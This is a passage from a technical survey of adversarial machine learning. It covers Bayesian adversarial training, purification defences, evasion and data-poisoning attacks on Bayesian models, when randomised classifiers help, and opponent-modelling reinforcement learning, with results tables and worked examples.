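A posterior is meaningful only if it comes from a single probability model. Ye and Zhu proposed an earlier scheme in 2018, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, that alternates between two random moves. Let $L(\tilde{\mathcal D},w)$ be the loss of weights $w$ on an altered dataset $\tilde{\mathcal D}$, and $c(\tilde{\mathcal D})$ the cost of altering the data that way. The learner draws weights that make the loss small, and the adversary draws data that make it large:

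$$p(w\mid\tilde{\mathcal D})\propto e^{-L(\tilde{\mathcal D},w)}\,p(w),\qquad p(\tilde{\mathcal D}\mid w)\propto e^{+L(\tilde{\mathcal D},w)-\alpha c(\tilde{\mathcal D})}.$$

Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both the learner's rule and the adversary's rule as its conditionals. Under the learner's rule, the joint distribution must have the form $e^{-L}\,p(w)\,g(\tilde{\mathcal D})$, where $g$ doesn't depend on $w$. But to match the adversary's rule, $g$ would have to be proportional to $e^{2L-\alpha c}$, which depends on $w$ for any useful loss.

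An example with two datasets and two sets of weights shows the problem. Suppose the loss is 0 when the weights match the data and 1 when they don't, and both datasets take the same effort to produce. The weights and data match 73% of the time after the learner moves, but 27% of the time after the adversary moves. Under a single joint distribution, these percentages would be equal. Here they depend on who moved last, as in a game where each side keeps responding to the other. This proves that the scheme's output is not a posterior, but not that the scheme protects classifiers badly.

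The framework of Arce and colleagues has a related gap. Their channel formally depends on the input and the weights, but the worst change also depends on the true label, and so do the attacks they simulate. Suppose a network gives class A a probability of 0.7 and class B 0.3. The worst change lowers A's probability to 0.4 if the label is A, and B's to 0.1 if the label is B. The training formula then gives the two labels these lowered probabilities, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The defender can still minimise the resulting loss, but that loss no longer comes from a proper likelihood.

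### The test on handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with a small Bayesian network. The attacker could change each image by up to 2, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Three of the defended networks were trained on different channels. The first channel was a one-step gradient attack with random noise added. The second was a mixture in which 40% of the altered images had only random noise and the rest came from one-step attacks with three different objectives. In the third, a separate neural network learned to produce damaging changes. The networks trained on the first and third channels also saw clean images half the time, which amounts to forecasting that half of all inputs arrive unaltered. When the network for the third channel trained only on altered images, its accuracy on clean images was 59% instead of 96%.

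The purification defences use the prediction-time formula. The defender draws $S$ sets of weights $w_s$ from the ordinary posterior and treats a sample of training images $x_i$ as the possible originals:

$$p(y\mid x')\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i\omega_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,w_s),\qquad \omega_{si}=\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,w_s)}{\sum_k p(x'\mid x_k,w_s)}.$$

The default was five sets of weights and 100 images. The formula is for offline purification, which counts every set of weights equally. Online purification counts a set more heavily the more likely it makes the received image.

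The table shows accuracy on clean images, under a one-step attack, and under a 50-step attack. The last two columns show the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit.

| Defence | Clean | One step | 50 steps | Log loss, clean | Log loss, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
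| One-step attack with noise | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attack | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Offline purification | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Online purification | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The network trained on the mixture lost no accuracy on clean images and still classified 70% correctly under the strong attack. The simulated attacks used in training took only one step and had a size of 1, half the size of those in the test, so the network's protection extended well beyond the attacks it had trained on.

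The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. Arce and colleagues trained that baseline on one-step attacks too, whereas Mądry and colleagues search for the worst change over several steps. The weak search also doesn't explain why the baseline classified only 44% of images correctly under a one-step attack, the kind it had trained on, or why it lost 9 points on clean images. The experiment shows that noise greatly improves this one-step version of adversarial training, but not that a random channel beats adversarial training with a strong search.

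Uncertainty about which attack to expect also accounts for little of the gain. Adding noise to a single attack raised accuracy under the strong attack from 0.14 to 0.67. Replacing that single attack with a mixture raised it only to 0.70, an increase within the variation between test sets. The noise may simply improve training, whether or not it represents the defender's beliefs about an attacker.

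Online purification has the highest accuracy under the strong attack, 0.81, but Arce and colleagues do not report whether the attacker took the purification step into account. If he only looked for changes that fool the underlying network, the attack was not designed to defeat purification. An attacker who knew about the defence would instead try to make his image look like an altered version of training images from the wrong class. That may be hard to do with a small change, because the defence works somewhat like a comparison with the nearest training images. Accuracy might therefore stay high against such an attacker, but confirming this would require testing an attack on the network and the purification step together.

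The log losses are a bigger problem for a defender who wants to weigh errors by how serious they are. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth would produce a log loss of 2.30. Both kinds of purification have higher log losses than that even on clean images, where they usually pick the right digit but give it a badly wrong probability. Under the 50-step attack, every method in the table has a log loss above 2.30. A defender could use these networks to choose the most likely digit, but she couldn't safely use their probabilities to calculate expected losses under a strong attack.

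Arce and colleagues also tested using the network's uncertainty to filter out pictures that weren't digits. They added pictures of clothing to the digits, attacking the digits to make the network unsure and wrong and the clothing to make it confident. They discarded the half of the images on which the network was least certain. The networks trained on the mixture and on the learned attacker were more accurate on the remaining images than either kind of purification at every attack strength.

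### Predicting numbers under attack

The same framework works for regression. The next table shows the root mean squared error in predicting wine quality, the energy needs of buildings and Californian house prices. Each pair gives the error on clean inputs and under a 50-step attack of size 2.

| Defence | Wine | Energy | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 / 15.19 | 2.32 / 8.55 | 0.20 / 0.43 |
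| Adversarial training | 0.76 / 6.46 | 2.41 / 6.26 | 0.31 / 1.69 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 / 1.09 | 2.27 / 2.93 | 0.23 / 0.52 |
| Learned attack | 0.79 / 0.90 | 2.25 / 3.71 | 0.33 / 0.41 |
| Online purification | 1.11 / 1.11 | 2.96 / 3.19 | 0.44 / 0.44 |

The wine results mean less than they seem to. Tasters scored the wines from 3 to 8, so a defender who limited predictions to that range could never be wrong by more than 5. The scores also have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so a model that ignored the chemical measurements and always predicted the average score would do about as well under attack as the best defence in the table, and better than purification does on clean inputs.

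The energy results are stronger evidence. Heating needs have a standard deviation of about 10, so an error of 2.93 under attack means the network trained on the mixture still predicts them well.

On the housing data, that network had a larger error under this attack than the undefended network (0.52 against 0.43), but a smaller error under an attack that also targeted the model's uncertainty (0.63 against 0.76). The error with adversarial training was almost four times the error with no defence, which is another sign that the baseline did not train properly.

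These channels either add randomness to standard gradient attacks or learn to produce damaging changes. None of them is based on a model of what an attacker wants, whereas the method of Gallego and colleagues simulates the attacker's decision. The framework could use a forecast from such a simulation as its channel, but these experiments don't test one.

### Bayesian models as targets

The undefended network in the digit test was Bayesian, so it averaged over many sets of weights. The 50-step attack still reduced its accuracy to 6%, although some researchers had hoped that such averaging would make a model hard to fool without any special defence.

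Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks designed for such models. The attacker chooses a quantity $g$ that the model predicts, such as a price, and a target $G^*$ for its average. He then looks for the altered input that solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\big(\mathbb E[g(x',y)\mid x',\mathcal D]-G^*\big)^2,$$

subject to a limit on the size of the change. He needs only samples from the model's predictions to estimate which way to move.

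In one example, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that uses a Bayesian neural network. The winery wants the agency's prediction to be higher but less certain. When the change to the measurements has size 0.7, the predicted probability that the wine scores above 7.5 rises from nearly 0 to more than 0.9.

Inside knowledge helped the attacker less than one might expect. When he tried to make the network predict a market value of 3 for the wine, not knowing the network's design made almost no difference. With a change of size 0.5, he missed the target by 0.73 if he had a third of the training data, by 0.43 if he knew only the seven most useful of the eleven measurements, and by 1.36 if he knew only the seven least useful.

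An attacker can also target the model's uncertainty. A Bayesian model's uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and from a lack of data. The attacker can't change the randomness by altering an input, but he can move the input to a region with few training examples, where the model is less certain. In a test on digits and letters, the network was normally confident about digits and unsure about letters. Changes of size 0.5 nearly erased the difference. It was easier to make the network unsure about digits than to make it confident about letters.

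Poisoning threatens both methods in a different way, because they assume clean training data. Purification even uses the training images as its possible originals. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who invents no data at all. He only deletes or duplicates genuine records. If he includes record $X_i$ a total of $k_i$ times, the posterior becomes

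$$p_k(w\mid X)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_i p(X_i\mid w)^{k_i},$$

where $k_i=0$ means that he has deleted the record and $k_i=1$ that he has left it alone. He picks the posterior he would like the analyst to reach and brings the real one as close to it as he can with at most $B$ changes:

$$\min_k\ \mathrm{KL}(p_{target}\,\Vert\,p_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i|k_i-1|\le B.$$

Allowing fractions of a record would make the problem convex, so any local minimum would also be a global minimum. Carreau and colleagues either solve that version and round the answer, or change one record at a time, choosing the change that appears to help most.

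They tested this on data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses. In the original analysis, access to the loans changed profits by an estimated −4.71 on average, with a 95% interval that included zero. Deleting or duplicating 20 records moved the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. This would give a policymaker who had seen no reason to expand the programme evidence that it raises profits.

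The attack on the loan data also shifted the estimated spread of profits considerably, which might alert a careful analyst. Other attacks were more precise. In a model of Boston house prices, 30 changes to a dataset of 404 records lowered the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 but left the estimated effect of a house's age almost unchanged.

The attacker in these tests knew the analyst's model and data, and the analyst didn't suspect him. He did not always need to know her prior, since he chose similar house records under two different priors. Removing duplicate records would not stop him, because he can attack by only deleting records, and deletions are much harder to notice than duplicates.

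## Attackers who respond to the defence, and when it helps to randomise

Most of the attackers in these tests chose their changes to suit the defender's model. The strongest argument for treating attacks as a game rests on this ability to respond. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an attack may become false once the defender acts on it, because the attacker can respond.

### A forecast that defeats itself

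The argument has four steps:

1. A defender who thinks an attack unlikely does less to stop it.
2. The attacker can find out, at least roughly, where her defence is weak.
3. He prefers the attacks that she guards against least.
4. The attack she thought unlikely therefore becomes likely, because she acted on her forecast.

In the toy problem with $c=4.5$, a forecast based on past records can set off the cycle of plain and disguised spam from the earlier game. A defender who has always used the medium filter has never seen disguised spam, so she forecasts none and switches to the lenient filter. From then on she alternates between the lenient and strict filters, always one step behind the attacker, and loses 8 on average, whereas she would have lost only 3 by keeping the medium filter.

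*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) studies how to divide a limited protection budget among sites. The defender should concentrate her resources on priority sites against chance events, but spread them against a strategic opponent. For example, suppose an attack would do damage of 10 at site A and 9 at site B, and each of her five units of protection reduces the damage at one site by 1. If the attack will hit A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, whatever she does, she should put all five units at A, for an expected damage of 6.6. But an attacker who sees this will hit B and do damage of 9. If she instead puts three units at A and two at B, he can do no more than 7 at either site.

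*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) similarly argues against applying methods designed for engineered systems to terrorism. Terrorists can research their options before they decide, which leaves a defender who relies on fixed probabilities poorly prepared. *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) reports that a committee of the US National Research Council also considered such probabilities problematic because terrorists adapt.

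The claim that the attacker can find the weak points is well supported. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy of it from enough of its decisions. The claim about the attacker's preferences is less general. If disguise lowers the spammer's payoff by 5.5, he sends plain spam even under the lenient filter, so a forecast that he won't disguise it stays true after the defender acts on it.

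### How far a conditional forecast answers the argument

A defender who uses ARA can answer this criticism, because her forecast $p_D(a\mid d)$ already lets the attack depend on the defence. If she knows that $c=4.5$, she gives disguise a probability of 1 under the lenient filter and 0 under the medium one, so she never makes the switch that led to such a large loss. Rios and Rios Insua discuss the criticism by Brown and Cox in their work on ARA for counterterrorism. Brown and Cox's argument refutes the use of a single forecast $p_D(a)$ for every defence, but not the use of a forecast that correctly predicts the attacker's response to each one.

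The defender's reply fails if she predicts the attacker's response wrongly. She may have the wrong payoffs for him, or he may know something she doesn't. Suppose only one of two features is open to attack, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the weak one and equally likely to be attacked. If she treats his choice as independent of which feature is weak, she gives him a one in two chance of success. But if he knows which feature is weak, he always succeeds, and her expected loss is twice what she estimated, even though each of her probabilities may be reasonable on its own. In a follow-up, Brown and Cox warn that attack probabilities may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. An ARA defender can avoid this mistake by making her attack probabilities depend on which feature is weak, but only if she realises that he might know.

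The reply also fails if the attacker keeps adapting after the response she modelled. Once a spammer has paid to develop one kind of disguise, the next may cost him only 3.9 instead of 4.5. He then disguises his mail under the medium filter too, and her loss rises from 3 to 7. To predict this, she would need to model how both sides learn over many rounds, not just his first response.

A Stackelberg leader must also predict the attacker's response to each defence, and if she predicts it wrongly, she makes the same mistakes as a defender using ARA.

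Tests of a defence can mislead in the same way. If researchers test a new classifier only on attacks designed for older ones, they measure its performance against a fixed $p(a)$, although real attackers will respond to the new classifier. Many published defences have turned out to be much weaker than first reported when researchers retested them against attackers who had adapted to them. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* describes a 2020 study that defeated thirteen such defences from leading venues.

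### When randomising can help

A defender can also make her defence harder to respond to by choosing it at random. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker reacts to.

Suppose first that the attack doesn't depend on what she does. Each defence $d$ then has a fixed expected loss, $\bar L(d)=\sum_a L(d,a)\,p(a)$. If she uses $d$ with probability $\sigma(d)$, her expected loss is

$$\sum_d\sigma(d)\,\bar L(d)\;\ge\;\sum_d\sigma(d)\,\min_{d'}\bar L(d')\;=\;\min_{d'}\bar L(d').$$

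An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so no mixture beats the best single defence. The same proof works with $p(a\mid d)$ if the attacker sees the drawn defence before acting, because each defence still has a fixed expected loss.

Randomising can help when the attacker reacts to her policy but cannot see which action she draws from it. In the inspection example, where he corrupts one of two features and she can check only one, suppose she checks feature 1 with probability $q$ and feature 2 otherwise. She loses $1-q$ on average if he corrupts feature 1 and $q$ if he corrupts feature 2. The larger of these is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$, where her expected loss is ½ even if he knows $q$. If she always checks the same feature and he finds out, she loses 1 every time.

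If the attacker isn't reacting to the defender, and the earlier forecast of a 60% chance that he corrupts feature 1 is right, her average loss would be 0.1 lower if she always checked that feature than if she used the even mixture. But the mixture is better once she thinks there is more than a one in six chance that he has worked out what she will do.

She can make this comparison without solving for an equilibrium. A decision model only has to include mixtures among her options and forecast his response to each of them:

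$$\sigma_{dec}=\arg\min_\sigma\,\sum_a p_D(a\mid\sigma)\sum_d\sigma(d)\,L(d,a).$$

The proof no longer applies, because a change in $\sigma$ also changes the attack. If the defender forecasts that the attacker will learn $q$ and corrupt the feature she checks less often, she will choose $q=\tfrac12$, which is also her equilibrium choice. An ARA defender who considers only single actions cannot find this solution. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) similarly separates learning the attacker's preferences from choosing a response, and allows the response to be random.

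### Mixing filters in the toy problem

Now suppose the spammer knows how often the defender uses each filter, but not which one she will use on his message. He compares $c$ with the average value of disguise across her filters. The table shows her best single filter and a best mixture for several known costs.

| Cost $c$ | Best single filter | Her loss | Best mixture | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
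| 5.5 | Lenient | 2 | Lenient only | 2 |
| 4.5 | Medium | 3 | Half lenient, half medium | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | Strict | 6 | Five-sixths medium, one-sixth strict | 3.5 |
| 2 | Strict | 6 | One-third medium, two-thirds strict | 5 |
| 0.5 | Strict | 6 | Strict only | 6 |

In the three middle rows, the mixture makes the spammer's gain from disguise equal its cost. If the defender uses the stricter filter very slightly more often, he prefers plain spam, and she loses barely more than the table shows. With $c=3.5$, using the strict filter for one message in six deters disguise, and she loses much less than if she used it for every message.

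Mixing helps only when the attacker's cost of disguise is intermediate. If the cost is too high, he would not use disguise anyway, and if it is low enough, nothing deters him. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) found a similar pattern on three real datasets. In its model, the learner announces a mixture of classifiers, and people who want a favourable decision alter their data without knowing which classifier will judge them. The best mixture can never do worse than the best single classifier, since using one classifier all the time counts as a mixture. When the cost of altering data was intermediate, even mixtures of two decision trees did better than the best deterministic classifier.

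The gains in the table depend on the defender knowing $c$. If she believes it is 4.5 and uses the lenient and medium filters half the time each, but it is actually 4.4, the attacker disguises everything and she loses 8.5. With the medium filter alone she would still have lost only 3. If she thinks $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 8, as in the earlier forecast, her best mixture uses the strict filter for one message in 24 and the medium filter for the rest. This lowers her expected loss only slightly, from 3.800 to 3.796.

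### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Vorobeychik and Li analysed a defender who uses classifier $h_1$ with probability $p$ and $h_2$ otherwise. The two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that fools one of them, and this also fools the other with probability $1-\Delta$. The defender's probability of error is then

$$1-\Delta+p\Delta\ \text{ if he targets } h_1,\qquad 1-p\Delta\ \text{ if he targets } h_2.$$

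She does best with $p=\tfrac12$, even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other on ordinary inputs, and her probability of error is then $1-\Delta/2$.

This protects her very little if both classifiers are accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. The attack may succeed less often if the classifiers disagree more on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. But Vorobeychik and Li saw a related effect in spam filters trained on Enron emails. Randomising between two filters made them harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew, probably because the filters became more alike.

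The defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without being designed for particular ones. Vorobeychik and Li suggest that ordinary spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack, while spear phishing, which is aimed at chosen victims, is closer to a targeted one.

Other detectors gain more from randomising. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý and colleagues (2014) let a network intrusion detector randomly vary its balance between false alarms and missed attacks. A rational attacker then had to use less efficient attacks, which substantially lowered the detector's expected cost. Dritsoula and colleagues' random thresholds work in much the same way.

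### Mixtures of neural networks

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to image classifiers. They proved that if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering inputs, the game has no equilibrium in which both sides make fixed choices, and that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better. Their own mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

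The experimental gain did not last. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, retested randomised ensembles and found them more vulnerable than even a single adversarially trained network. In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when mixing two classifiers helps against an attacker who pays no penalty. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which he can make each classifier err. Let $m$ be the share on which he can make either one err, but not both with the same change. An even mixture has an error rate under attack of

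$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-m),$$

which is lower than both $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ exactly when $m>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. Otherwise the defender can do no better than to use the less vulnerable classifier alone.

In the inspection example, $\eta_1$, $\eta_2$ and $m$ are all 1, and the formula gives ½. Two neural networks rarely complement each other this well. Suppose an attacker can fool each network on the same half of all images, and on four-fifths of those images the same change fools both. Then $m$ is 0.1, and mixing lowers the error rate only from 0.50 to 0.45. If the attacker could fool the second network on 65% of images, mixing would not help.

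Dbouk and Shanbhag use this result to explain why the mixture of Pinot and colleagues failed. Its second network had no resistance to attack, so $\eta_2$ was 1 and the condition was hard to meet. They also show that uneven weights are never the only best choice for two classifiers. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which concerns an attacker who incurs a penalty.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and proved that approximate equilibria then exist under broad conditions. The defender's lowest achievable risk is the same whether the attacker sees her mixture before he moves or commits to his attack first. She therefore gains nothing by keeping the best mixture secret, as long as she hides which classifier she draws each time. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures were only a little over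 one percentage point more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training, and a mixture of two networks took about four times as long to train.

### When a better single classifier exists

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit of randomising with points on a line. Half the data belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns only points below −½ to class +1, and another only points above ½. The attacker can make either classifier wrong every time, but choosing between them with equal probability reduces the error rate to three-quarters, because the attacker has to guess which way to move each point at 0.

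A third classifier that always answers −1 would do better than the mixture, since it is wrong only half the time whatever the attacker does. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two classes, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well against such an attacker. This deterministic classifier answers +1 only when the random classifier's probability of answering +1 exceeds a suitable threshold. Randomising can therefore help only if the defender is restricted to a set of classifiers that leaves this one out, such as linear classifiers. In the inspection example, it helps because she cannot check both features.

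The result does not extend to three or more classes. Suppose images A, B and C belong to different classes and are equally common. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same in-between image, but cannot do this for all three. A deterministic classifier gives each in-between image one label, so it can protect at most one of the three originals, and the attacker succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. If the classifier instead chooses at random between the two possible labels, the attacker succeeds only half the time. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several distributions in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identifies three conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help.

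All these results are about the average number of errors, which is the wrong measure if the attacker needs to succeed only once. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues mention a model in which the attacker can make several independent attempts. If each attempt has an even chance of getting past a random classifier, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Resending an input doesn't help against a classifier that always gives the same input the same answer. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to make classifiers that add random noise to their inputs consistent in this way. The defender draws the noise in advance, reuses the same draws for every input, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers, which keeps the performance of the original classifier.

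## Repeated encounters, opponent models and self-play

A defender who faces the same attacker many times can learn from the results instead of specifying every payoff in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program uses the rewards from its actions to learn which actions to take. In the decision-theoretic version, the program learns to predict the opponent's behavior and acts on those predictions. In the game-theoretic version, it either computes an equilibrium from the payoffs it has learned or trains against an opponent who is also learning.

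### Why ordinary Q-learning fails

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,d)$ of the total future reward from taking action $d$ in situation, or state, $s$. After each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,d)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,d)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{d'}Q(s',d')\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much one experience changes the estimate, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

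The method assumes that an action in a given state always has the same chances of each result. An opponent who adapts breaks this assumption, because the reward also depends on the opponent's actions, which change in response to the player's.

*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a game from a set of AI safety tests. The defender opens one of two boxes, which contain rewards of 50 and −50. The opponent keeps a running average of her choices, with more weight on recent ones, and puts the reward of 50 in the box he thinks she is less likely to open. Over 5,000 rounds, an ordinary Q-learner ended up with an average reward of about −20.

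A defender who alternated between the boxes would beat this opponent in every round after the first, because he always expects her to reopen the box she has just opened. But the Q-learner in this test had only one value for each box and no record of its last choice, so it could not learn to alternate.

### Threatened Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual model of a single agent who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. Gallego and colleagues add an opponent to get a threatened Markov decision process, which has six parts:

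$$(\mathcal S,\ \mathcal D,\ \mathcal A,\ T,\ R,\ p_D).$$

The first three parts are the set of states, the set of the defender's actions and the set of the attacker's actions. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $R$ gives the probabilities of the defender's reward. Both depend on what both sides do. The last part, $p_D(a\mid s)$, is the defender's forecast of the attacker's action in state $s$.

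She now keeps a separate estimate for each pair of actions, and averages over her forecast when she values the next state:

$$Q(s,d,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,d,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{d'}\sum_{a'}p_D(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',d',a')\Big].$$

To choose an action, she compares

$$Q(s,d)=\sum_a p_D(a\mid s)\,Q(s,d,a).$$

This is the ARA rule for simultaneous moves, with learned values in place of known utilities. It treats an attack's effect on the defender separately from its probability. In the toy problem, a disguised message that arrives under the medium filter would also lower her estimate of the lenient filter's value, because she would now expect disguise to be more likely. An ordinary Q-learner would change only its estimate for the medium filter.

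The simplest forecast counts the opponent's past actions. With a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over probabilities that she can update by counting, the forecast is

$$p_D(a)=\frac{m_a+h_a}{\sum_{x}(m_x+h_x)},$$

where $h_a$ is the number of times he has chosen $a$ and $m_a$ is a starting count that expresses her prior beliefs. Suppose the toy defender starts with a count of 1 for each kind of spam, then sees eight plain messages and two disguised ones. She puts the probability of disguise at 3/12, and the lenient and medium filters both have an expected loss of 4. One more disguised message would make the medium filter better. If she thinks the spammer is changing his habits, she can multiply the old counts by 0.8 each round, so that only about the last five actions matter.

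Gallego and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the opponent's policy stays fixed. The proof does not cover an opponent who learns, so only experiments support using the method against such an opponent.

The method also assumes that each side sees the other's actions and rewards afterwards. Gallego and colleagues argue that defenders can usually learn an attacker's actions eventually from intrusion logs and forensic traces. This argument is least convincing for evasion attacks, since the defender may never record a successful one as an attack.

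### Learning how the opponent thinks

A defender who only counts her opponent's past actions treats him as a level-0 player. A level-2 defender simulates a level-1 opponent, who counts her actions and learns by the same rule. She keeps a second table with her estimates of his future rewards, updates it after each round, and uses it to forecast his next action.

If she doesn't know his level, she can run several models of him at once. Each model $M_i$ has a count $n_i$, which goes up by 1 whenever the model correctly predicts his action, and the probability of each model is proportional to its count:

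$$p(M_i)=\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Gallego and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating, but it gives the more accurate model less weight than Bayes' rule would for an opponent of one fixed type. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, their probabilities settle at about 64% and 36%, whereas under Bayes' rule the better model's probability would approach 100%. Keeping weight on both models could help against an opponent who changes type, but it also means that a poor model keeps influencing the forecast.

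### Results in the box game

The next table shows the approximate average reward in the box game against the opponent who tracks her choices.

| Defender | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | −20 |
| Level 1, counting recent actions | 0 |
| Level 2 | 40 |

The level-2 defender did almost as well as possible. She opened a box at random in one round out of ten to keep exploring, so she would have averaged only 45 even with perfect predictions.

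In the gridworld version, the defender walks through a room to reach a box and loses 1 point for each step. The ordinary Q-learner did even worse than before, while the level-2 defender again had a net gain. The learning rates hardly affected the level-2 defender's result, but her average reward fell from 46 to 49 with an initial exploration rate of 1% to only 15 to 16 with a rate of 50%.

Play against a level-2 opponent settled at the equilibrium, with each side choosing each box half the time. A level-3 defender could exploit this opponent, but she failed to exploit a level-1 opponent because she overestimated how far he reasoned. A defender who used both models assigned most of the probability to the correct one and regained the advantage.

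Gallego and colleagues also compared their method with MBOM, an algorithm that models opponents at several levels of reasoning. They used matching pennies, in which the defender wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 otherwise, so the equilibrium value is 0. Both methods averaged about 0.45 against an opponent with a fixed policy. Against a simple learner, their defender with several opponent models averaged 0.42 and MBOM averaged 0.37. Against an opponent that reasoned about the defender, their method averaged 0.86 and MBOM averaged 0.14.

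### Repeated Chicken

In these experiments, each player gets 0 if both yield and −4 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets −2 and the other gets 1. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields.

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, found that play between two ordinary Q-learners kept cycling. When they replaced one with a level-1 learner, which counted its opponent's actions, play settled on the equilibrium that favoured the level-1 learner. Gallego and colleagues also tested a stronger opponent, WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its strategy faster when it is losing. A later paper added LOQA, which chooses its actions partly to influence what the other player learns.

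| Learner | Opponent | Who yields in the end | Her reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Ordinary Q-learner | Opponent | 1 |
| Level 1 | WoLF-PHC | Learner | −2 |
| Level 2 | WoLF-PHC | Opponent | 1 |
| Level 1 | LOQA | Learner | −2 |
| Level 2 | LOQA | Neither | −4 |
| Several models | LOQA | Learner | −2 |

An opponent model therefore helps only if it fits the opponent. The level-2 learner's model predicted that LOQA would yield, as WoLF-PHC had, but LOQA never did. The learner with several models inferred that LOQA would not yield and took a payoff of −2, the most it could get against LOQA.

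The learner's definition of a state can matter as much as her model of the opponent. Gallego and colleagues tested a learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copied her previous move. She learned to cooperate when her state included a memory of the previous round, but drove the opponent to defect when it did not.

### When no model fits the opponent

The opponent in the box game was neither a level-1 nor a level-2 learner, yet the defender still profited, whether she used a level-2 strategy or several opponent models. Gallego and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to misspecification. But this opponent closely resembles the level-1 model, since both respond to how often the defender has opened each box. The test therefore shows that the defender can tolerate a small error in her model.

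LOQA is a harder test, and the level-2 learner failed it. The learner with several models did better because one of its models could represent an opponent who almost always makes the same choice. If none of the models had predicted the opponent's actions, the counts would not have changed. The counts only rank the models against each other, so the learner should also monitor how often the best one is right.

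### Minimax-Q and Nash-Q

The game-theoretic versions of Q-learning also keep an estimate for every pair of actions, but they value the next state differently. Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, uses the reward that the defender can guarantee herself by randomising:

$$V(s')=\max_\sigma\min_a\sum_d\sigma(d)\,Q(s',d,a),$$

where $\sigma(d)$ is the probability that she chooses $d$. Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q, from 2003, extends this to games in which the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. It keeps a table of values for each player, treats the entries for $s'$ as the payoffs of a one-round game, and uses the defender's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of that game.

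In the box game, minimax-Q would lead the defender to choose at random and average 0 against any opponent. The level-2 defender got 40 by exploiting a predictable opponent, but a level-3 opponent could exploit her in turn.

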